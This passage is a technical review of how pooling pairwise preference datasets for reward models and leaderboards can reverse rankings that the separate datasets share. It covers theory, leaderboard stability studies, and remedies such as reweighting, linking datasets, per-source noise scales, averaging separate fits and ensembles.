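The formula for the logistic loss holds exactly if developers freeze the language model and train only the final linear layer on its features, as Pukdee and colleagues did with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the experiment on four public datasets. More often, developers train the whole network. The features then change during training, and differently for each dataset and for the pool. The weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ no longer refer to the same features, so their average has no useful meaning. The formula then holds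 only approximately, for small changes, with the gradient of each reward gap in place of $d_k$.

A flexible network can also avoid reversals in a way that a simple linear model can't, by weighing features differently on different prompts. Suppose dataset 1 contains only coding prompts and dataset 2 only chat, and the model has separate accuracy and length weights for each kind. Then $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ involve different features, and the pooled model keeps both sets of weights unchanged, so no agreed order is reversed on either kind of prompt. How the model scores responses to a legal question, which belongs to neither kind, depends on how the network generalises from its training data. Neither the comparisons alone nor any theorem discussed here determines that.

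Pukdee and colleagues define their connectivity measure for any class of reward functions and compute it for two-layer networks. For linear rewards, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of feature differences. In the accuracy and length example, if both features vary equally among the responses to be scored, the pool is five times as well connected per comparison as either dataset. This higher connectivity reduces only random errors.

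Sun and colleagues prove that a neural Bradley-Terry model trained on enough comparisons recovers the true reward differences. Their theorem assumes that one true reward function exists and that annotators' errors follow the same distribution for every pair. Two groups of annotators who value length differently would violate these assumptions. The error bound also shrinks slowly when there are many features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it shrinks like $n^{-\kappa/(\kappa+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the number of features, and $\kappa$ is a constant that reflects how smooth and regular the reward function is. With $\kappa=4$ and 4,096 features, a million times more data would shrink this factor by little more than 1 per cent. Reward models learn much faster in practice, presumably because real rewards depend on far fewer directions, but the theorem doesn't explain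 this speed.

### Losing a unanimous preference

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) examines which basic requirements can still be met when rewards must be linear in features. In its model, every voter ranks all the responses, so every pair has equally many comparisons. One requirement is Pareto optimality, which means that if every voter ranks one response above another, the combined ranking must too. The other is pairwise majority consistency, which applies only when a linear reward can produce the majority ranking.

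The paper proves that training violates both requirements for a wide class of convex losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss. Bradley-Terry does respect unanimity when each response can be scored independently and every pair is compared equally often, so the features cause its failure to respect unanimity here.

The proof uses six responses in three close pairs, and each response has two features. $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number, and a constant in the original is set to one half.

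| Response | Features | Response | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $(2,\ 1)$ | $a'$ | $(2-\varepsilon,\ 1)$ |
| $b$ | $(1,\ 1)$ | $b'$ | $(1-\varepsilon,\ 1)$ |
| $c$ | $(0,\ 0)$ | $c'$ | $(-\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon/2)$ |

A majority ranks them $a, a', b, b', c', c$, which fits weights of 1 and 4. The rest rank them $c', c, b', b, a', a$, which fits weights of −1 and 0. Everyone ranks $c'$ above $c$.

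A linear reward can agree only if the second weight is more than twice the first. But the comparisons between the three close pairs have far more influence on the fit. If three quarters of the voters are in the majority, scores of about 1.51 for $a$, 0.76 for $b$ and 0 for $c$ fit these comparisons best, which requires weights close to 0.76 and 0. The model then ranks $c$ above $c'$. These two responses have almost the same features, so the model predicts a nearly even split between them with any moderate weights, and correcting their order would barely reduce the loss.

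The same construction gives a reversal if we treat the two groups of voters as two datasets. For each group, some set of weights ranks every pair as that group does, so Bradley-Terry training on that group alone reproduces its ranking, with $c'$ above $c$. Training on the pooled data puts $c$ above $c'$. Both datasets compare all 15 pairs equally often, so Bradley-Terry could not reverse any order they agree on if it fitted a separate score to each response.

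The guarantee for least squares still holds here because the two structures are proportional, but it is less useful than it seems. If every verdict counts as a margin of 1, least squares fitted to the majority alone already ranks $c$ above $c'$, even though every voter in the majority prefers $c'$. The two fitted models disagree, so there is no shared order for pooling to preserve.

Ge and colleagues also look for better rules. One is *leximax Copeland subject to PO*, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes, as far as a linear reward allows, and never contradicts a unanimous preference. It satisfies both requirements, but pooling two groups can change a ranking they share. In one example with seven responses, groups of five and three voters each produce a ranking with $a$ first and $b$ second. When the groups are pooled, $b$ beats all six other responses and $a$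 beats five, so $b$ comes first.

A linear version of Kemeny's method keeps any complete ranking that both groups share, but it can violate unanimity. Forcing it to satisfy unanimity can make it lose the shared ranking. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and don't test whether these rules train better language models.

### What one more comparison does

With free scores, a win never hurts the winner under Bradley-Terry. Once responses share features, much less is certain.

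Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, fine-tuned six Llama models on UltraFeedback with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model itself instead of training a separate reward model. After a training step on a pair, the preferred response's score sometimes fell, and the rejected response's score sometimes rose.

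What they can guarantee is that the *gap* moves the right way. Start from trained weights at a well-defined minimum of the loss, and add a comparison with a small weight $\varepsilon$, in which $y$ beats $z$. Let $s$ be the current gap between $y$ and $z$, $g$ its gradient with respect to the weights, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For the Bradley-Terry loss, the gap grows by approximately

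$$\varepsilon\,(1-\sigma(s))\;g^\top H^{-1}g.$$

This is positive whenever $g$ isn't zero, because $H$ is positive definite at such a minimum. The change is larger when the verdict is more surprising. The result holds for neural networks, but only for small changes near a minimum. For linear rewards with a convex loss and a suitable penalty, Bareilles and colleagues prove the result for any number of added comparisons between $y$ and $z$.

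For any other pair, whose gap has gradient $h$, the change is proportional to $h^\top H^{-1}g$, which can be positive or negative. In dataset 1 of the accuracy and length example, suppose annotators prefer a response that is one unit more accurate and one unit longer. Under the logistic loss, this preference raises the weight on length about 7.5 times as much as the weight on accuracy, because the dataset contains little evidence about length, so it reduces the lead of accurate, short responses over inaccurate, long ones on every other prompt.

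Winning a comparison can even lower a response's rank. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three responses and two features. Response $a$ has features $(1,0)$, $b$ has $(2,0)$ and $c$ has $(0,1)$. If annotators prefer $a$ to $b$, the weight on the first feature has to fall, since $b$ has more of that feature. The score of $b$ falls twice as far as that of $a$, so $a$ gains on $b$, as it should. But the score of $a$ still falls, while that of $c$ stays the same. If $a$ was only just ahead of $c$, its win over $b$ puts it behind $c$. Pooling can thus reverse the order of $a$ and $c$ even if $a$ wins every comparison in the second dataset and $c$ doesn't appear there.

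Fageot and colleagues also identify features for which a linear model with a ridge-type penalty never lowers a response's score because it won a comparison or raises it because it lost. The simplest such model sorts the responses into categories and gives each response the score of its category plus an adjustment of its own. For example, a video's score might combine a score for its YouTube channel with one for the video itself. A comparison then also affects the scores of other videos on the same channel, including those nobody has compared.

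General-purpose features rarely qualify. In simulations with up to 15 responses and 15 randomly generated features, the guarantee usually failed when responses far outnumbered features. A language model has vastly more possible responses than features. The guarantee was much more likely to hold when each response had its own score as well as the features, but this is of limited use for a reward model because most of the responses it scores don't appear in any comparison.

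## How can reversals be found and prevented when datasets are merged?

No published study appears to have counted how many rankings shared by the separate datasets are reversed by a reward model trained on the pooled data. The closest evidence comes from leaderboards, which fit a Bradley-Terry model to comparisons among a fixed list of language models, and from a few experiments with reward models trained on mixed data. Neither source gives a rate of reversals, so anyone who merges datasets has to check for them directly.

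### Uneven match-ups on leaderboards

Chatbot Arena's votes accumulate over months, while the organisers add and retire models and users start asking for different things. The early and late votes are in effect two datasets with different comparison structures, and the leaderboard pools them.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited 243 public models and found that the organisers had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of them, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of a day's battles, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3 per cent. The share of multilingual prompts rose from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025.

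Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of retiring a model, using four models and two kinds of task. Win rates depended on the task, with one model beating another 90 per cent of the time on the first task but only 20 per cent on the second. The simulation ran 2,000 battles, mostly on the first task in phase one and mostly on the second in phase two. When one model retired after phase one, the final Bradley-Terry ranking was completely different from the ranking with all four models present throughout. The retired model's early losses still counted, but it had no phase-two battles in which to offset them with wins on the second task, so those losses continued to raise the rating of a model that had beaten it early.

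In a second simulation, seven models had fixed true ratings. Bradley-Terry recovered their order when every pair of models could be compared, but misplaced four of the seven when only certain pairs could be. The same ratings generated all the results, so the errors came from noise and missing comparisons. The first simulation is closer to the reversals discussed here, because different models are better at its two tasks. But Singh and colleagues didn't rank the models separately in each phase of that simulation, so we can't tell whether pooling reversed an order that both phases shared.

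Very small changes to a set of real votes can change which model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) changed the leader by removing 0.003 per cent of Chatbot Arena's votes. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) changed the leader by adding nine votes to 57,477, even though the model already rated higher won each of the nine. This is possible because Bradley-Terry always gives a favourite less than a 100 per cent chance of winning, so each further win still raises its score. In the running example, B overtakes A in much the same way, by beating C.

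These are worst cases, because Oyarhoseini and colleagues chose the nine votes for their effect. Thirty randomly chosen changes hardly moved the ranking. The ranking from MT-bench, a smaller set of human judgments, was much more robust. Changing its leader took 92 deletions from 3,355 votes, and adding up to 5 per cent more votes did not change it. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts explain the difference.

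### Reward models trained on mixtures

Mixing datasets often improves a reward model's average accuracy. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) reports that, with the training set fixed at 10,000 pairs, an equal mixture of counselling preferences and a second dataset gave the best average accuracy over a counselling test set and RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models. However, such an average can rise even when the model reverses some rankings that both datasets share.

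The most detailed comparison is in Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi's *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). They ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model. In each round, they collected preferences on 1,000 prompts, using responses from the latest version of the model. They then trained the next reward model on the newest data alone, on all the data so far, or on a fixed-size sample drawn from every round so far.

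Training on all the data gave the best results, while the constant-size sample did only slightly better than the newest data alone. Most of the benefit seems to come from having more data. But a single large reward model, rather than human annotators, supplied every label, so the four datasets differed in which responses they compared and not in the preferences behind the labels. Theory favours pooling in that case. The experiment can't show what happens when annotators disagree.

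Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one model on helpfulness data, one on harmlessness data and one on both, which comes closer to a test with real disagreement. To count reversals, one would only need to score the same pairs of responses with all three models.

### A check for reversals

The check itself is simple:

1. Fit the same kind of model to each dataset alone and to the pool. If the fit uses a penalty, let it grow with the amount of data.
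2. List the pairs of responses that all the separate fits rank the same way.
3. Count how many of those pairs the pooled fit ranks the other way, and record the size of the leads.

For a leaderboard, this check takes minutes. Huang and colleagues' search for the most influential votes is more demanding, but it handles about 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a personal computer. Training a separate reward model on each dataset takes about as much compute as one extra training run on the full data. The list of pairs should come from prompts outside the training data, since a model may have memorised the verdicts it was trained on.

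Some reversals will happen by chance, so the count needs a baseline. For a fixed list, one can simulate both datasets many times from the pooled scores, keeping the actual comparison counts, and repeat the check each time. In the running example, A and B would reverse in only about 1 per cent of simulations, so a single set of scores is unlikely to explain the reversal. For reward models, a simpler baseline is to divide the pooled data at random into parts of the original sizes and retrain on each part. Random parts don't differ systematically, so any reversals between them reflect sampling and training noise.

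Tiny leads also inflate the number of reversals. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the new leader's confidence interval to lie wholly above the old leader's, they had to alter 13 times as many votes on average to change the ranking. Reporting reversals separately for pairs with clear leads would make the total more informative.

Once the check finds a reversal, the next step is to find the comparisons that caused it. Huang and colleagues estimate the effect of each vote, drop the most influential votes, and refit to confirm that the order changes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues add up these effects over all the votes that involve one model. The same sum can be computed over one dataset's comparisons of one pair. In the running example, dropping either dataset's comparisons with C would put A back in front.

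### Collecting comparable data

The safest remedy is to give every group of annotators the same list of pairs, in the same proportions. This rules out reversals under least squares and makes them unlikely under Bradley-Terry if the list avoids lopsided pairs. Comparing every pair equally often prevents reversals under both methods, but the Arena's 243 models would require 29,403 pairs. Comparing new responses equally often with a few reference responses requires fewer pairs, but it prevents reversals only among the new responses.

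Such designs conflict with the most efficient way to collect votes. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena return to active sampling, which sends votes to pairs whose ranking is still uncertain. This reduces random error quickly, but the mix of pairs being compared then changes from month to month. For reward models, a vendor that judges only Spanish prompts can't use the same list as one that judges only code, and the first campaign can't include responses that don't exist until a later one.

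### Reweighting

An analyst can also change the comparison structure after collection by weighting each comparison's term in the loss. Dropping a vote, as Huang and colleagues do, is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

Reweighting works well in the Simpson's paradox example because both groups compared D with F and E with F. If each group's comparisons of a pair are given the same total weight, D beats F 60 per cent of the time and E beats F 50 per cent of the time, so D is again ahead of E, as it is in both groups. The reweighted estimates are less precise, however. By the usual formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the 110 comparisons of D with F are equivalent to about 36 equally weighted ones.

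The running example has no such solution, because each dataset lacks one of the pairs with C. Weights can't supply the missing comparisons, so the only way to make the structures proportional is to discard every comparison with C. Weighting whole datasets doesn't help much either, since B stays ahead unless one dataset counts nearly eleven times as much as the other. Multiplying the direct comparisons of A with B by more than 3.25 puts A first, but the analyst would have to know in advance that this pair needed extra weight.

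Pooled reward-model data have many such gaps. For example, annotators for the other sources never judged the off-topic responses in the *Nemotron-Cascade* data.

Filtering is an extreme form of reweighting. For *RightDiff*, a large language model writes a judgment of each pair, and the developers discard any judgment that contradicts the dataset's label. Pairs on which the annotators and the model disagree therefore tend to drop out. The filtering probably makes the sources more consistent with one another, but only by moving them all toward one model's judgments.

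### Linking the datasets

If annotators can still make new comparisons, they can judge the pairs missing from their datasets. Suppose each group in the running example did this, and its verdicts matched its existing scores. The first group would nearly always prefer A to C, and the second would slightly prefer B to C. About 20 such comparisons from each group would return A to first place under least squares, and 24 would do so under Bradley-Terry. With 50 from each group, the two structures would be identical. Because there are only three responses, neither method could then reverse an order that both groups share.

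Image-quality research has linked datasets on a larger scale. TID2013 contains over 3,000 images with different kinds and degrees of distortion, and LIVE contains 779. TID2013's annotators had compared only distorted versions of the same picture, so its comparison graph was split into separate pieces. Researchers first added 15,000 comparisons between different pictures and with undistorted originals. *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale* (Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues, 2019) then linked TID2013 to LIVE with just 946 comparisons on 158 pairs. Each pair combined an image from one dataset with an image of similar quality from the other.

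LIVE's original scores were ratings, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also used pairwise comparisons within LIVE to convert the ratings to the common scale. Distances on the merged scale had a rank correlation of 0.764 with the preferences in the linking comparisons. The fit is reasonable, but it is not an independent test, because the same comparisons helped set the scale.

Linking assumes that an image or a response has the same quality for everyone who judges it. This may be roughly true for visible distortion, but when replies concern politics or safety, a third group of annotators who make the links adds its own preferences to the pool. If there are only a few links between datasets, the scores of everything on either side also depend heavily on them. Links are essential when two datasets have no responses in common, but they don't prevent reversals unless they also make their comparison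 structures more alike.

### A noise scale for each dataset

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues let the amount of noise differ between datasets. In LIVE, the ratings were 0.8 times as noisy as pairwise comparisons, while in TID2013 they were 1.24 times as noisy. Bradley-Terry can be changed in the same way by giving each dataset its own precision, as in the model of decisive and hesitant annotators.

In the running example, this extra parameter is enough to prevent the reversal. With the first group's precision set to 1, the best fit gives the second group a precision of about 0.22 and puts A 0.46 above B. The second group's lower precision accounts for its milder verdict on C, so B's larger win over C no longer counts against A. The same change can be made in a reward model by multiplying each score difference by a number that depends on the source.

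A noise scale can't reconcile groups that disagree about the order. In the P, Q, R example, the two groups rank P and R in opposite orders, and no positive precision can turn one order into the other. The fitted model still ranks Q above P.

It is also hard to decide which kinds of comparison need separate noise estimates. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suspected that people are less consistent when they compare two different pictures than when they compare two versions of one. An experiment with ten participants found no clear difference, so they kept a single scale for both, but so small an experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

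### Conditioning on the source

A reward model can take the source or the annotator as an extra input. The source has to interact with the response, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the ranking. If each response gets its own unconstrained score for each source, the model is equivalent to a separate fit for each dataset, so the developer still has to choose one source's scores or combine them. Sharing some weights between sources reduces noise but can also reintroduce reversals.

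Some methods look for groups without using source labels. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains several reward models, called experts, and a router that sets how much each expert contributes to a trajectory's score (a trajectory is a sequence of a robot's states and actions). On simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks, this predicted preferences more robustly than strong single-model baselines. But if the router's only input is the trajectory, the combined system still gives each trajectory one score, so it can represent a complicated reward but not two groups that score the same trajectory differently.

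### Averaging separate fits

Fitting each dataset separately and averaging the scores is the only remedy that guarantees every order the datasets share, whatever their comparison structures. If response A scores higher than response B in every dataset, it also scores higher in any weighted average with positive weights. This holds for least squares, Bradley-Terry and neural reward models.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Pooled fit | Average of the separate fits |
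|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.20 | −0.04 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| C | −0.60 | −0.12 | −0.36 | −0.36 |

When the two datasets' scores are averaged, A stays 0.2 ahead of B, as in both datasets, and the Bradley-Terry gap stays at 0.405. If both datasets rank one response above another, the average does too, even if one dataset's scores are stretched or shifted first. An analyst can therefore put the scores of decisive and hesitant groups on a similar scale before averaging. The choice of scale can affect the ranking only of pairs on which the datasets disagree.

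When the datasets agree, averaging the separate fits gives a less precise estimate than pooling. Each separate fit estimates the gap between A and B from only ten direct comparisons, while pooling also creates an indirect comparison through C. The variance of the estimated gap is proportional to 1/20 with averaging and 1/45 with pooling. If one set of scores governed both datasets, averaging would make the standard error 1.5 times as large.

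A more serious weakness is that each fit infers the results of comparisons that its annotators never made. In the P, Q, R example, the averaged Bradley-Terry scores rank P first, R second and Q last, with gaps of about 0.2. This matches the shared preference for P over Q, but it reverses the other two pairs, where annotators preferred Q to R and R to P, each by 100–1. The second group never compared Q with R, yet its inferred gap between them slightly outweighs the first group's direct evidence.

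With separate fits, each dataset must also have enough data to meet the conditions for a unique fit on its own. A response that appears in only one dataset has no score in the other. Dividing the data more finely, by annotator instead of by vendor, protects more agreements but makes these problems worse.

One of Aiyer and Shao's algorithms offers a partial solution for very small samples. If one response wins $W$ of $d$ direct comparisons, the usual estimate of the gap is $\ln(W/(d-W))$, which is infinite when either response wins every comparison. The algorithm instead uses $H_W-H_{d-W}$, where $H_k=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k$ and $H_0=0$. A 6–4 result gives 0.367 instead of 0.405, and a 10–0 result gives 2.93. The bias of this estimate shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows, so averaging many of them works well.

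### Csató's objection to separate scoring

Separate scoring that is neutral and ignores the order of the datasets can't be self-consistent. Csató's proof uses four responses and two rounds of comparisons. In the first round, response 1 beats response 4, and nobody compares 2 or 3 with anything. In the second round, 1 draws with 2, and 3 draws with 4.

Responses 2 and 3 are interchangeable within each round. In the first round, neither is compared with any other response, and in the second, swapping 2 with 3 and 1 with 4 leaves the results unchanged. A neutral method must therefore give 2 and 3 equal scores in each round, so they stay tied however those scores are combined.

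Self-consistency requires a different answer. If 2 and 3 are ranked equally, then 1 and 4 have each drawn with an equally strong opponent, and 1 has also beaten 4, so 1 must rank above 4. But then 2 drew with the stronger response and 3 with the weaker one, so 2 must rank above 3, which contradicts the assumption that they are equal. Pooled least squares also ranks 2 above 3, giving 1 and 2 a score of 0.5, and 3 and 4 a score of −0.5.

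The problem can occur even without such tiny rounds, which leave some responses unconnected. In Csató's proof that self-consistency conflicts with order preservation, both datasets are connected, and responses 1 and 2 tie in each. Averaging keeps them tied, but self-consistency requires 2 to rank higher.

Csató concludes that organisers who want a self-consistent ranking have to wait for all the results before they score anyone. This is good advice for a sports season, because a team that wins in the first round is the same team in the second. It is less convincing when the rounds come from different judges. Response 1's win over response 4 in the first group is weak evidence of how much a draw with response 1 should count in the second. Self-consistency assumes that each response has one strength across all the data, which may not hold if the two groups of annotators value different things.

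Averaging avoids the conflict between separability and self-consistency only because it uses who made each comparison, which the pooled counts don't record. The result therefore depends on how the analyst divides the data. If the analyst shuffled the 120 comparisons of the running example into two halves that each resembled the pool, both halves would put B ahead of A, and so would their average. The analyst should divide the data according to real differences between annotators or campaigns, and should choose the division before seeing the rankings.

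### Ensembles and weight averaging

For reward models, averaging separate fits means using an *ensemble*, in which several models score each response and the training procedure combines their scores. Taking the mean preserves every order on which the models agree. Taking the lowest score, which is called worst-case optimisation, does too. If every model scores A above B, the model that gives A its lowest score gives B an even lower one, so B's lowest score is below A's.

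Subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the models' mean score removes the guarantee that a response every model scores higher will rank higher. Suppose one model scores A at 1 and another scores it at 5, while both score B at 0.9. Both models score A higher, but A's mean is 3 and its variance is 4, so subtracting the variance leaves A with −1, below B's 0.9.

An ensemble must run every model on every response, which slows reinforcement learning and uses more compute. *Weight averaging* avoids this by averaging the models' parameters into one network. This gives the same scores as the ensemble if the reward is linear in fixed features, but it may not in a neural network. For example, suppose the reward is $a\,b\,x$, where $x$ is a feature and $a$ and $b$ are weights in successive layers. One model has weights 2 and 1, and the other has −1 and −2, so both score a response at $2x$. The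 averaged weights are 0.5 and −0.5, which give $-0.25x$ and reverse every ranking. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point are less likely to differ this much, but a reversal is still possible.

Wolf and colleagues tested these methods on their four rounds of preferences, training all the reward models from the same starting point. With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither the mean ensemble nor weight averaging clearly beat the newest reward model alone, and pooling all the data worked better than either. With 160 million parameters, the mean and worst-case ensembles performed nearly as well as pooling by the fourth round. Because one model supplied all the labels, there was no disagreement between annotators for averaging to handle, and the test could show only its loss of precision. That loss seems to shrink as the separate models improve. Whether an ensemble beats pooling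 when annotators disagree remains untested in this setting.

### Correcting the pool toward one dataset

Sometimes one dataset matters more than the others, for example because its annotators resemble the intended users. Hermes, van Heerwaarden and Behrouzi (2024), in *Multi-Attribute Preferences*, fit Bradley-Terry to the pool first and then correct the scores toward the primary dataset. If $\hat u$ is the vector of pooled scores and $L_0$ is the loss on the primary data alone, the corrected scores $\alpha$ minimise

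$$L_0(\alpha)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\alpha-\hat u\rVert^2.$$

Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives the primary dataset's own scores, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the pooled scores. Suppose dataset 1 of the running example is the primary one. In a least squares version, which adds $\lambda\lVert q-\hat q\rVert^2$ to the sum of squared errors, A stays ahead of B while $\lambda$ is below about 11.4. The correction can therefore remove a reversal only if the penalty is weak enough for the primary data to outweigh the pool.

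The method also tests whether each secondary dataset is worth adding. It divides the primary data into three parts and predicts each part from the other two, with and without the secondary dataset. It accepts the dataset if the average prediction loss falls, or rises by no more than a small tolerance. Hermes and colleagues prove error bounds for the case where the useful datasets are known and all of them compare the same pairs, each a constant number of times. Such datasets have proportional structures, so pooling them was already least dangerous. The method also allows datasets with different structures, but rarely compared pairs contribute little to the average loss, so a dataset can pass the test even if it reverses their order.
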